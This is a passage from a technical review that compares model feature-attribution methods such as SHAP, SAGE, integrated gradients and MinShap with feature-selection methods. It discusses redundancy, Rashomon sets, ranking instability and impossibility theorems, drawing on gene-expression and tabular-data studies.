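Several methods change the attribution procedure to bring its results closer to those of a selector. SAGE keeps the Shapley formula but applies it to the model's performance instead of its output, so $v(S)$ is how much the expected loss falls when the features in $S$ are known. This reveals features that change the output without improving it. Suppose the target is $s$ and a model has learned $s + 0.5z$, where $z$ is independent noise with variance 1. The mean absolute SHAP value of $z$ is 0.40. Under squared error, its SAGE value is −0.25 because using $z$ makes the predictions worse.

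Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested SAGE as a feature selector on synthetic data with six relevant features. They trained XGBoost on 100 resampled versions of each data set and kept the six highest-ranked features. With 200 cases of the rarer class per feature, SAGE usually recovered the exact subset, while mean absolute SHAP rarely did. The stability scores were 0.81 for SAGE and 0.69 for mean absolute SHAP. With 100 cases per feature, no method recovered the subset more than occasionally.

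Shapley effects did about as well as SAGE even though they measure variation in the model's output, not its performance, so measuring performance cannot fully explain the improvement. It may matter more that both methods compute one Shapley value for the whole data set, whereas mean absolute SHAP averages many local ones. The tests cover only two ways of generating data. SAGE values are also still Shapley values, so symmetry applies. In the duplicate example, SAGE gives the copies 4.5 each and $x_3$ only 1, an even larger gap than with SHAP.

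Greedy PIG addresses redundancy by attributing in rounds. In each round, it runs integrated gradients, keeps the highest-scoring features, and fixes them at their actual values in the reference input before scoring the rest again. Axiotis and colleagues prove that ordinary integrated gradients with a zero reference gives equal scores to redundant features when the model responds only to the largest of them. Copies of one strong feature can then fill the top of the ranking. Once Greedy PIG fixes one copy at its full value, the others can no longer change the output, so they score zero.

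Whether this solution works depends on how the network uses the copies. The model $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 + x_3$ adds them, so fixing $x_1$ doesn't change the contribution of $x_2$. Greedy PIG therefore still picks $x_2$ before $x_3$. Only retraining after the first choice would show that $x_2$ is unnecessary.

Axiotis and colleagues tested Greedy PIG on Criteo, a data set for predicting ad clicks. They ranked the features using a network trained on all of them, then trained new networks on the top ones. With ten features, the validation loss was 0.4627 for Greedy PIG (using five integration steps) and 0.4641 for integrated gradients. With 30 features, the losses were 0.4509 and 0.4533. Greedy PIG's losses were lower in both cases, but only by about half a percent or less.

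MinShap, proposed by Zheng and Raskutti, replaces the Shapley formula's average contribution over all orders with the minimum, so it selects a feature only if that feature adds something in every order. In the chain example the minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so only $x_3$ is selected. This is correct if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition they call null monotonicity.

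LOCO and GCM test whether a feature still matters given all the others. LOCO retrains the model without the feature. GCM checks whether the feature and the target remain correlated after removing what the other features predict about each. In four simulations with 20 features and 3,000 examples, MinShap had higher accuracy and F1 scores (which penalize both missed features and false selections) than LOCO, GCM and the lasso. The subsets it selected also overlapped more between runs, with average Jaccard indices of 0.78 to 0.98, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO. MinShap did worse than LOCO and GCM on small samples.

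On California housing data, MinShap with a random forest kept three of the eight features, and the mean squared error was 0.346. GCM kept seven, with an error of 0.316, so the error was about 9% higher with the shorter list. With XGBoost, MinShap kept four features, and the difference in error was under 1%.

MinShap fails on all three of the earlier examples. In the duplicate example, each copy adds nothing after the other, so MinShap drops both and keeps only $x_3$. In the XOR example, each input adds nothing when it comes first, so MinShap drops both. MinShap also drops the suppressor, which adds nothing when it comes first but raises the explained variance from 20% to 100% when it comes second. Zheng and Raskutti rule out these cases in their guarantee for the method by assuming that the smallest sufficient subset is unique, that independence does not arise from exact cancellation, and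 that the target does not influence any feature. These assumptions are reasonable for many data sets, but a researcher who already knew that they held would have less need to explain a low overlap.

### Subsets from a wrapper search compared with SHAP

Adair, Thomson and Brownlee (2024), in *Explaining evolutionary feature selection via local optima networks*, compared SHAP with the subsets that a wrapper search passes through. They used logistic regression, not a neural network, on 569 breast tumours with 30 features. The search adds or removes one feature at a time as long as this improves cross-validated accuracy, then switches three random features in or out and starts again. From 30 random starting points, it found 458 local optima, which are subsets that no single change it tried could improve. Of these, 428 had accuracies of around 96%.

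Adair and colleagues ranked the features by how often they appeared in the 428 good subsets and compared this ranking with one based on SHAP. Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.30, so the two rankings agree on the order of about 65% of the pairs. For random rankings of 30 features, tau has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the agreement is weak but probably real. With the model's coefficients in place of SHAP values, tau was 0.57.

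How often a feature appeared in good subsets was also a poor guide to whether it appeared in the very best ones. Mean concavity was in almost 90% of the local optima but in fewer than 20% of those with accuracy above 96.1%. Mean area was in only 42% of the 428 good subsets but in all of the most accurate ones. Adair and colleagues conclude that discarding features with low SHAP values before a wrapper search could remove valuable parts of the search space.

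The evidence that the two lists answer different questions is weaker than it looks, because the best subsets differ so little in accuracy. The best accuracy overall was 96.49%, and the best in two of the clusters of similar subsets was 96.14%, a difference of two diagnoses among 569 tumours. With no separate test set, the features that distinguish the best subsets may partly reflect which tumours were in the data. The results of a noisy search would correlate weakly with SHAP even if both methods were meant to find the same features.

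### When the two questions should have the same answer

Critics can object that this view could be used to excuse almost any result, since no comparison could reveal a fault if every low overlap only showed that the lists answer different questions. But the duplicate and suppressor examples depend on correlated features, and the XOR example depends on an interaction. Without correlated features or interactions, the two questions have largely the same answer.

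Suppose the features are independent and the model adds up a separate effect for each, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. Both versions of SHAP then give feature $j$ the score $g_j(x_j)$ minus its average. If the model is accurate, a subset $S$ explains

$$V(S) = \sum_{j \in S} \mathrm{Var}\big(g_j(x_j)\big)$$

of the target's variance. The best subset of $k$ features is simply the $k$ with the largest individual variances. In a linear model with normally distributed features, these are exactly the $k$ with the largest mean absolute scores. A filter that can detect the shape of each effect should find them too. Axiotis and colleagues prove a related result for integrated gradients: when the features do not interact in the model, each score equals the gain from adding that feature alone.

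Even then, the two lists can still differ, because variance gives more weight to rare, large effects than mean absolute value does. A mutation present in 1% of patients that raises the output by 10 has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.20 and a variance of 0.99. A normally distributed feature with variance 1 and a weight of 0.5 has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.40 and a variance of 0.25. SHAP ranks the common feature first, but a selector that minimises squared error keeps the mutation.

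*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that feature independence makes interventional and observational Shapley values equal, but that these values are still uninformative for some non-additive models. If the model multiplies $d$ independent features with mean zero, every feature gets the same score, $f(x)/d$, even when their values differ.

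Researchers can roughly check whether these conditions hold. A table of correlations shows whether features have close substitutes, and an additive model that predicts as well as the network suggests that interactions matter little. On the breast data of Bontonou and colleagues, the lasso predicted slightly better than the network, so interactions would be unlikely to explain a low overlap. Correlation is still a good explanation, because many genes carry nearly the same information.

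Each explanation can also be tested on the features that appear in only one list. If duplicates are responsible, a feature found only in the network's top $k$ should have a near-duplicate in the selected subset. A suppressor should be nearly uncorrelated with the target on its own but informative once the model includes the feature it corrects. If interactions are responsible, a wrapper that starts from all the features should recover what a filter missed. None of these explanations applies when the features are nearly independent and their effects nearly additive. Low overlap then points to sampling error, a selector that barely distinguishes between features, a network that has fitted noise, or attribution scores that misdescribe the network.

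## The view that no single correct list exists

Even when the selector and the network's ranking address the same question, there may be no single correct list. If many features carry the same information, many subsets predict equally well, and so do many networks that rely on different features. The selector picks one of these subsets and training produces one of these networks, so the two lists can easily differ, and on this view low overlap is normal.

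The statistician Leo Breiman named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. As *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes, Breiman's original work already pointed to feature importance, which varied between models that performed equally well. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, use the standard definition of a Rashomon set. It contains every model in a class $F$ whose loss $L$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss $L^*$:

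$$R_\epsilon = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}$$

Model class reliance, a measure that Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed in 2019, gives the range of a feature's importance across the well-performing models in a given class.

This range can be wide even when the features are not exact copies. Take two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and let the target be their sum plus noise of variance 1. The best linear model gives each feature a weight of 1 and has a mean squared error of 1.00. A model that uses only $x_1$, with a weight of 1.95, has an error of 1.10, as does the matching model for $x_2$. Each single-feature model explains 77.6% of the target's variance, compared with 79.6% for the best model. With 100 test examples, the expected difference in error between the best model and either single-feature model is about 1.5 standard errors, so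 the test would often fail to distinguish them. At a tolerance of 0.1, all three models are in the Rashomon set, and the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ ranges from 0 to about 1.6 across the set.

On this view, the data do not determine a single correct list of features. A particular trained network still has definite SHAP values once the analyst has chosen a reference, but another network with the same accuracy might give a different list.

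### Networks and statistical tests on five cancer data sets

Bontonou and colleagues made this comparison on five sets of gene measurements, including the breast data described earlier. They trained a multilayer perceptron (the small network in the earlier examples), a graph neural network that combines genes whose activity is correlated, and several simpler models. The table gives balanced accuracy on held-out samples.

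| Task | Samples | Genes | Perceptron | Graph network | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 tumour types | 9,853 | 15,401 | 94.3% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Breast tumour or surrounding healthy tissue | 1,210 | 13,946 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Five breast cancer subtypes | 916 | 13,896 | 87.4% | 87.1% | 92.3% |
| Breast tumour or healthy tissue | 1,384 | 14,373 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Any tumour or healthy tissue | 17,600 | 14,368 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

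Researchers trained each network ten times from different starting weights and ranked the genes with integrated gradients. They then compared the top 10 and top 100 genes with those from DESeq2, edgeR and mutual information. The perceptron and the logistic regressions tended to choose similar genes, but their lists differed substantially from those of the statistical methods. The differences were larger on the other four data sets than on the 1,384 breast samples.

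The rankings differ in how closely they follow each gene's t-statistic. On the breast data, the scores from DESeq2, edgeR and mutual information had Spearman correlations of about 0.9 with the t-statistic, while those from the perceptron and logistic regression had correlations of about 0.45. Two random rankings of 14,373 genes would almost always have a correlation within 0.03 of zero, so both models did favour genes that differ between the classes, but they followed the size of the difference much less closely than the tests did. The learned models' correlations were lower on the mixed tumour data, where the graph network's top 100 genes had t-statistics much like those of randomly chosen genes, although its accuracy was 99.4%.

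Redundancy within the trained perceptron helps to explain this. Bontonou and colleagues found that the top 10% of its genes were enough to preserve its predictions on the breast data, and so were the other 90%. Other models were less redundant. Logistic regression with a squared-weight penalty needed about 25% of the genes, and masking a small part of those disturbed its predictions. The perceptron behaved the same way on the breast cancer subtypes.

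In the breast data, models retrained on only the 100 lowest-ranked genes reached the best accuracy available. On the subtypes, the highest-ranked genes did only slightly better than the same number of lowest-ranked genes, with random genes in between. If the lowest-ranked genes predict as well as the highest-ranked ones, there is little reason to expect a separate selection method to choose the network's top genes.

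A perceptron trained on a small set of genes chosen by DESeq2 or mutual information outperformed one trained on the same number of genes ranked highest by integrated gradients for the original perceptron. Bontonou and colleagues suggest that the original perceptron quickly reached 100% training accuracy, so it did not have to use the genes that differ most. If this is right, integrated gradients may have correctly described a network that did not rely on the most informative genes.

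The breast data are an extreme case because most of the genes differ between the classes. The tumours come from one research project and at least some of the healthy samples from another. A common processing pipeline reduces technical differences between the projects, but any that remain could make many genes separate the classes by project instead of by disease. The comparison is still a fair test of how the methods behave on such data, but it can't show that diseases in general leave a signal in nearly every gene.

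### Ten thousand models with nearly the same accuracy

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows how a routine setting can determine which genes a researcher reports. Bensmail trained logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue across many cancers, using the 1,000 genes that varied most. The setting, $C$, controls the strength of the models' squared-weight penalty, with a smaller $C$ giving a stronger penalty. Bensmail fitted models with 100 values of $C$, from 0.001 to 1,000, on each of 100 train-test splits. Such a model has only one best solution for given data and a given $C$, so the models within a split differ only because of $C$.

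Mean accuracy was 98.4% and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the strongly and weakly penalised models, but their top genes differed much more. The top 50 lists at the two ends of the penalty range had a Jaccard index of 0.505, so they shared about 34 genes. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits and for weakly penalised models in none. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

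These counts come from LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on random variations of an example. SHAP showed a similar dependence on $C$. For both methods, Bensmail averaged signed scores over 200 patients near the decision boundary, so a ranking by mean absolute value over all patients might differ.

The models are also less interchangeable than the accuracy figures suggest. They misclassify only about 1.6% of samples, so the difference of 0.21 percentage points is about an eighth of all their errors. Bensmail acknowledges that the strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. Boosted decision trees, a different kind of model, consistently gave high ranks to 13 of the 16 genes typical of the strongly penalised models, but to neither of the two typical of the weakly penalised ones. Someone could reasonably prefer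 the strongly penalised models' list for its accuracy and its agreement with the trees, although neither shows that the listed genes cause cancer.

Researchers commonly try a grid of settings, average the explanations and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the explanations of 100 models, trained with ten values of $C$ on each of ten data splits, and reported 50 genes. With a grid centred at $C = 0.01$, none of the 12 genes most typical of weakly penalised models appeared in any report. With a grid centred at $C = 10$, each appeared in roughly 40% to 100% of the reports, while HMGCS2 appeared in none. The models in the two grids differed in mean accuracy by only 0.06 points. If the researchers set aside the 25 genes common to the whole range of $C$ and shortlisted ten of the rest for laboratory work, the two grids' shortlists shared an average of 2.4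 genes.

In a typical report from a grid between 0.01 and 10, 41 of the 50 genes were also in the top 50 of a single fitted model. The matching model depended on the centre of the grid, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers. The list therefore looked like the explanation of one model, but that model was an accidental result of the choice of grid.

Bensmail trained 100 deep networks on each split of the data, changing only the random seed. Their SHAP explanations were mostly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite. But in 79 splits, a minority of two to seven networks formed a separate cluster, and the least similar pair had a similarity of −0.96. The minority's accuracy was almost the same as the majority's.

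This reversal may be less serious than it looks. The SHAP scores explained the network's raw output for one class, before it was converted to a probability. Adding the same function to the raw outputs of both classes changes those scores but none of the probabilities. LIME, which explained the probability, found a single group in every split. A pure change of sign would also leave a ranking by absolute value unchanged.

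The largest disagreement came from refitting models on different patients. Bensmail reconstructed a workflow that Joshua Lewis and Melissa Kemp had published for predicting radiation resistance from 22,835 genes in 915 tumours. The 20 refits had an average AUC of 0.81. Any two shared only about nine of their top 50 genes, though this was far more than the 0.1 expected by chance. Bensmail averaged the refits' absolute SHAP scores to reconstruct a list of 50 genes, which is not the published list. No refit had more than 23 of these genes in its top 50, and no gene was in the top 50 of every refit.

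The choice of patients to explain had little effect on which genes ranked highest. When Bensmail explained one refit on two separate groups of 40 patients, the top-50 lists had a Jaccard index of 0.89, or about 47 shared genes. When Bensmail explained two refits on the same 40 patients, the index was 0.11, or about ten shared genes. Each model's list was therefore fairly stable across patients, but it was specific to that model and did not characterize the cancer data as a whole.

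### Each method's agreement with itself

If a network's top genes change from one training run to the next, no single list from a selector can match them all. The overlap between two methods is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how consistent each method's results are across runs.

Changing only a network's starting weights can greatly change which features rank highest. Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks at a time on three tabular data sets, varying the starting weights, the order of the training examples or the dropout (which switches off random units during training). They compared pairs of similarly accurate networks on examples that both assigned to the same class. The top-$k$ sets generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied. Varying the starting weights also tended to produce the fewest networks close to the best accuracy, so the number of good models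 is a poor guide to how much their explanations differ. The study compared explanations of single predictions, and a global ranking could be steadier because it averages over many examples.

Global rankings can be unstable too. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) trained networks on two data sets, of 60 and 120 samples, with measurements of proteins, lipids and metabolites (small molecules) in lung cells, some infected with influenza. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value and repeated the training ten times. Some of the metabolites with the best average ranks fell to the middle in individual runs. Others usually ranked near the bottom but occasionally near the top, so a single run could have made them look important.

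Claborne and colleagues also added up to 4,000 features of pure noise to the metabolite data. As they added more, the ranking of the original metabolites moved further from the noise-free ranking. Resizing the layers to suit the larger input made one network's rankings more stable but its predictions worse. In a network with larger layers, keeping the original sizes gave more stable rankings.

The top features remained useful even though the lists were unstable. On the harder classification task, random forests trained on the top 10% of features had average AUCs of 0.75 and 0.71 for the two network designs, while the networks averaged 0.71 and 0.76. Redundancy among the features would produce both the unstable lists and the steady performance, although with so few samples some of the instability is probably noise.

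Self-agreement puts a limit on how far two methods can agree with each other. Suppose the network places feature $i$ in its top-$k$ set with probability $p_i$, and the selector keeps it with probability $q_i$, when each run uses its own random resample of the data. Two runs of the network then share $\sum p_i^2$ features on average, two runs of the selector share $\sum q_i^2$, and one run of each shares $\sum p_i q_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

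$$\sum_i p_i q_i \le \sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\sum_i q_i^2}$$

so the average overlap between the methods cannot exceed the geometric mean of their self-overlaps. The same holds after subtracting chance. Write $R_{NN}$ and $R_{SS}$ for the average self-overlaps of the network and the selector, and $R_{NS}$ for the overlap between them. With $a$ features in the top-$k$ set, $b$ in the selected subset and $d$ in total, the ratio

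$$\frac{R_{NS} - ab/d}{\sqrt{(R_{NN} - a^2/d)(R_{SS} - b^2/d)}}$$

is the correlation between $p_i$ and $q_i$ across the features. It is 1 if the two methods favour the same features equally strongly, and 0 if they overlap only as much as chance predicts.

If the network's top 50 features and a selected subset of 50 share 18 features on average across two studies with 1,000 features each, the overlap exceeds the 2.5 features expected by chance.

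| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the network share | 20 | 45 |
| Two runs of the selector share | 30 | 45 |
| Network and selector share | 18 | 18 |
| Highest possible average for network and selector | 24.4 | 45 |
| Ratio | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Studies A and B both have a raw overlap of 36%. In study A, the methods tend to pick similar features, and most of the disagreement comes from the instability of each method. In study B, both methods are stable and consistently pick different features.

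Pairs of the refits that Bensmail reconstructed share only about nine of their top 50 genes. This limits even a selector that returns the same 50 genes every time to sharing at most about 21 with a refit on average. An overlap of 20 would therefore be close to the maximum, even though it would look mediocre.

The network and the selector should run on different resamples when computing $R_{NS}$. If they share one, both may pick a feature because of the same sampling accident, which can push the overlap above the limit. The self-overlaps also need different resamples. Bontonou and colleagues found that logistic regressions trained from ten random seeds shared more than 92% of their top 100 genes, but these models had the same training data and, in theory, only one solution. DESeq2 gives one ranking per data set, so its self-overlap on the same data is always 100%. Neither figure measures how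 much the list would change with new patients.

If a method produces similar lists each time it is run, that can count against the view that no single correct list exists. In the Korean survey, for example, the full models ranked much the same features highest in every split, so an unstable SHAP ranking cannot explain the near-chance overlap between those features and the wrappers' subsets. Stability does not show that a list is correct, however, since a selector that always kept the first 50 columns would be perfectly stable.

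### Uncertainty from a limited number of explained examples

Even for one fixed model, a global ranking is an estimate, because it averages scores over a finite number of examples. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024) illustrates this with a tree-based model of bicycle rentals. Neuhof and Benjamini drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations each and used the same model to rank the seven features by mean absolute SHAP value in each sample. The working-day feature ranked above the month feature in 69.4% of the samples, and the two swapped places in another 29.1%.

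They turn this uncertainty into a confidence interval for each rank. For every pair of features, a paired t-test checks whether the mean scores differ:

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the mean difference between the two features' absolute scores over $n$ examples, and $s_D$ is the standard deviation of those differences. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that score significantly higher, and its worst is the total number of features minus the number that score significantly lower. A correction for multiple tests ensures that all these rank intervals simultaneously contain the true ranks with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Keeping every feature whose interval reaches into the top $k$ gives a set that contains the whole true top $k$ with at least that probability. The set may have more than $k$ members, which shows how uncertain the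 cutoff is.

Suppose two features differ by 0.05 in mean absolute score, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across examples. With 50 examples, $t$ is 1.2, which is too low to settle their order. With 1,000 examples, $t$ is 5.3, which is easily significant when only seven features are compared. But ranking 14,373 genes involves over 200 million one-sided comparisons, and the strictest threshold requires a $t$ of more than 6, so even 1,000 examples would normally be too few to settle the order of two genes that differ by this much.

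In simulations, the intervals from Neuhof and Benjamini covered the true ranks almost 100% of the time when the target was 90%, so they are wider than necessary. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, criticise the correction for reducing power too much. Their test for a top-$k$ set compares each member with each feature outside the set, and accounts for the analyst having chosen the members for their high scores. It verifies the set only if every comparison is significant, so it needs no further correction. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed scores, but Goldwasser and Hooker found the test valid and somewhat conservative in practice even when the scores were mildly correlated.

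Explaining more examples makes the ranking for one network more precise but gives no information about other networks. To account for variation between trained models, Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their method to random forests trained on different samples of 3,000 people from a criminal-justice data set, treating each forest's importance scores as one observation. With ten forests, several ranks were still uncertain. With this approach, a narrow interval means that the average ranking over many trained models is estimated precisely, but any single model's ranking may still differ from that average.

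### Groups of features and sets of good models

One reply to this view is that researchers should report groups of correlated features instead of individual ones. This works well in the two-feature example, where the data determine the importance of the pair but not how to divide it between the two features. The individual score of $x_1$ ranges from 0 to about 1.6, but the combined contribution of $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a mean absolute value of 1.58 in the best model and 1.56 in the model that uses only $x_1$.

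Real groups are harder to define. In the MCIR experiment described earlier, counting correlated groups made the new method's top 30 only slightly more consistent. Bontonou and colleagues tested which gene sets with known biological roles were over-represented among each method's top 100 genes. Several methods shared some cancer-related sets, but the overlap remained limited, especially for the 33 tumour types. In the reconstructed radiation study, half of Bensmail's 20 refits had no significantly over-represented set, and the most frequent set appeared in only two.

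Bensmail also replaced the 1,000 genes in the tumour data with principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of genes. The differences between strongly and weakly penalised models then disappeared. This suggests that correlation causes the disagreement but does not prove it, because the compression also discarded much of the data. A researcher who used the components would still have to turn them back into genes.

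Another reply is to measure importance across many good models. Bensmail describes a method by Gabriel Laberge and colleagues that keeps only the statements on which every model in the Rashomon set agrees, such as "feature A matters more than feature B". The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of features unranked. It is stable for the chosen set of models, but it may rank very few pairs. In the two-feature example, it could not rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ against each other, or a third feature with a modest score against either.

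Keeping only the features that recur in many models gives a list, but often a short one. In Bensmail's simulations on the tumour data, 56 genes ranked in the top 50 of at least 30% of the models, including about half of the 11 genes found only in the strongly penalised models. Raising the threshold to 70% left 24 genes and none of those 11. Pooling the logistic regressions with the deep networks and boosted trees gave 19 genes at 70% and eight at 90%. Across the 20 radiation refits, only about four genes met the 70% threshold, and usually none met 90%.

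These methods can recover a stable core when one exists. The 25 genes common to the whole range of $C$ appeared in every simulated report, whatever grid the researcher used. But a strict threshold also drops genes that matter in only some of the good models, and the genes that pass a lenient threshold depend on which models the researcher included. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting how often each feature reaches the top $k$ alongside any combined ranking, so readers can see how much of the list belongs to the core.

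## The view that attribution scores are themselves unreliable

The three views so far assume that the global ranking correctly describes the trained network. If it does not, low overlap with the selected subset may only reflect errors in the scores, and high overlap may be unrelated to what the network learned. People who doubt the scores want the attribution method tested before anyone compares its ranking with the subset.

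Any serious error in the attribution scores can cause a low overlap, but only systematic errors can cause a high one. Random errors push the overlap towards the level expected by chance, so they cannot explain why two top-ten lists from 100 features share six members. A systematic error could, as in the earlier case where attribution scores and gene tests both favour highly active genes.

### How scores can put features in the wrong order

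Changing only the reference input can reverse a global ranking. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 1 to each of two symptoms, coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. Symptom A occurs in 90% of patients and symptom B in 50%. If the reference is a patient with neither symptom, the mean absolute scores are 0.90 for A and 0.50 for B. If the reference is the average patient, they are 0.18 and 0.50. Both references are reasonable, but A ranks first with one and second with the other. A careless reference can distort the ranking more. With an all-zero reference and unstandardised data, body temperature in Celsius gets a large score from almost any non-zero weight, because the comparison is with a patient at 0 degrees.

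Correlated features cause trouble because masking breaks up combinations that always occur together in the data. Let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, let $x_3$ be independent, and give each a variance of 1. Suppose the trained model is

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1.5x_3$$

On real data the first two terms always combine to $x_1$, so the pair moves the output less than $x_3$ does. But the mean absolute interventional scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 2.39, 1.60 and 1.20, which puts $x_3$ last. Training may not remove the large opposing weights. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every example, gradient descent on a linear model preserves the initial random difference between their weights unless weight decay shrinks it. Observational scores avoid the problem here (0.40, 0.40 and 1.20), but they can give credit to features that the model ignores. The order within a correlated pair may also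 mean little. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes ranking two collinear features as a coin flip.

A feature can have large gradients but little effect on the output. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is almost a straight line with slope 1, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. Its mean absolute gradient is about 6.4, so ranking by that measure would put this feature above one with a constant weight of 5, which has about five times the effect. Integrated gradients largely avoids this error because the positive and negative swings cancel along the path.

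The opposite problem, saturation, affects whole examples as well as features. If a network outputs a probability $p$ through a logistic function, its gradients are proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a patient with a predicted probability of 50% and about 0.001 for one at 99.9%. In a ranking by mean absolute gradient, one borderline patient can therefore count as much as 250 confident predictions, so the global ranking for an accurate network mostly reflects a few borderline patients. Analysts can avoid this by explaining the raw score instead of the probability.

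Averaging scores across patients adds a further problem, even when every individual score is right. Suppose a gene scores 1.2 in a subtype that makes up 5% of patients, where it is the most important gene, and zero in everyone else. Its global score is 0.06. Any gene that scores 0.1 in every patient ranks above it, and a dozen such genes would keep it out of the top ten. A t-test between that subtype and the other patients could easily select the gene. The two lists would then disagree even though the network uses the gene and the attribution method found it. Ranking genes within each subtype solves this if the subtypes are known. Otherwise, the share of patients for whom the gene reaches the top ten would still reveal it.

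All of these faults have partial remedies, so they are reasons to use attribution carefully rather than abandon it. Two sets of theoretical results give stronger reasons to doubt attribution.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) studies attribution methods that have both the completeness property described earlier and linearity, which concerns how scores behave when a model is a sum of simpler ones. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. In a model that adds up a separate function for each feature, each method scores feature $j$ as the value of that feature's function minus the function's reference level.

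This is enough to show the problem with a single feature. Let $x$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and take three functions, each mirrored with the opposite sign for negative $x$:

| Function for positive $x$ | Output at $x = 0.5$ | Effect of a small increase | Score at $x = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.5 | Output rises | 0.5 |
| $3x$ up to 0.25, then $1 - x$ | 0.5 | Output falls | 0.5 |
| $2x$ up to 0.25, then constant | 0.5 | No change | 0.5 |

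All three have an average output of zero and are zero at $x = 0$, so SHAP and integrated gradients with a zero reference both give each a score of 0.5. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether a slightly higher value would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorems generalise this example to any rule that uses the attribution scores for one input to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near that input. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it easily is for neural networks, the rule's guaranteed true-positive and true-negative rates add up to at most 1, which is no better than random guessing. This is because, as in the table, a flexible model can behave in almost any way near the input and compensate elsewhere so that the scores stay the same.

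Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to common uses of attribution, such as finding spurious features and advising someone how to change a decision. In their experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to random guessing on these tasks. They recommend defining the question and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. For instance, an analyst can enter higher blood pressure values for a patient to see whether the predicted risk rises.

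This is a serious objection to reading a patient's SHAP scores as predictions of what would happen if the features changed. It is weaker against a global ranking, which is used to answer a different question and draws on many examples. In the table, the mean absolute scores over the whole range are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.44. They do not show the direction of the effect near 0.5, but they correctly show that all three models use the feature. In an additive model, a feature's mean absolute SHAP score is zero only if its function is constant over the data, and the safe-discard theorem described earlier extends the guarantee to other models if the analyst shuffles the columns. The impossibility theorems are also worst-case results. They show that scores can fail for some models in the class, but not how often trained networks are among those models.

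### An irrelevant feature with the largest Shapley value

The second theoretical criticism applies even to exact Shapley values, so better approximation would not address it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares them with a logical definition of relevance. Under this definition, a set of features explains a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take, and if removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

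One example has three binary features. The output is $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1, and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. At the input $(1, 0, 1)$ the output is 0. The only minimal set of features that guarantees this output when fixed is $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant to it. With all inputs equally likely, however, the Shapley value of $x_3$ is 0.125, because the Shapley formula also averages over cases in which $x_1$ is unknown, where knowing that $x_3$ is 1 raises the expected output.

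*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* gives a more striking example, a function of four binary features that outputs 1 if $x_4$ is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. At $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ the output is 0 because all three of the other features are 1. Fixing those three guarantees this output whatever the value of $x_4$, so $x_4$ is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

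The value for $x_4$ is easy to derive. In a random order, $x_4$ is equally likely to arrive after 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the other features. The probability that exactly two of them are 1 is then 3/8, 1/2, 1/2 or 0. Before $x_4$ arrives, the expected output is half of this probability, because $x_4$ is 1 only half the time. Its arrival removes the half, so

$$\phi_4 = \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12\left(\tfrac38 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 0\right) = \tfrac{11}{64} \approx 0.17$$

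The same paper proves that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. The construction takes a function that is 0 at one input and 1 at every input that differs from it in one feature, and adds a feature that can switch the whole function off. The paper also gives lower bounds on how many functions show related faults, but describes them as fairly loose. For five features, the bound guarantees that at least 14 of the roughly 4.3 billion Boolean functions give a relevant feature a Shapley value of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva exhaustively searched functions with up to four features and concluded that the faults are not at all uncommon. However, small truth tables may be a poor guide to trained networks.

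The refutation was rejected by NeurIPS in 2023, and its authors recommend reading the public reviews. But *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of a companion paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), which makes the argument with a decision tree.

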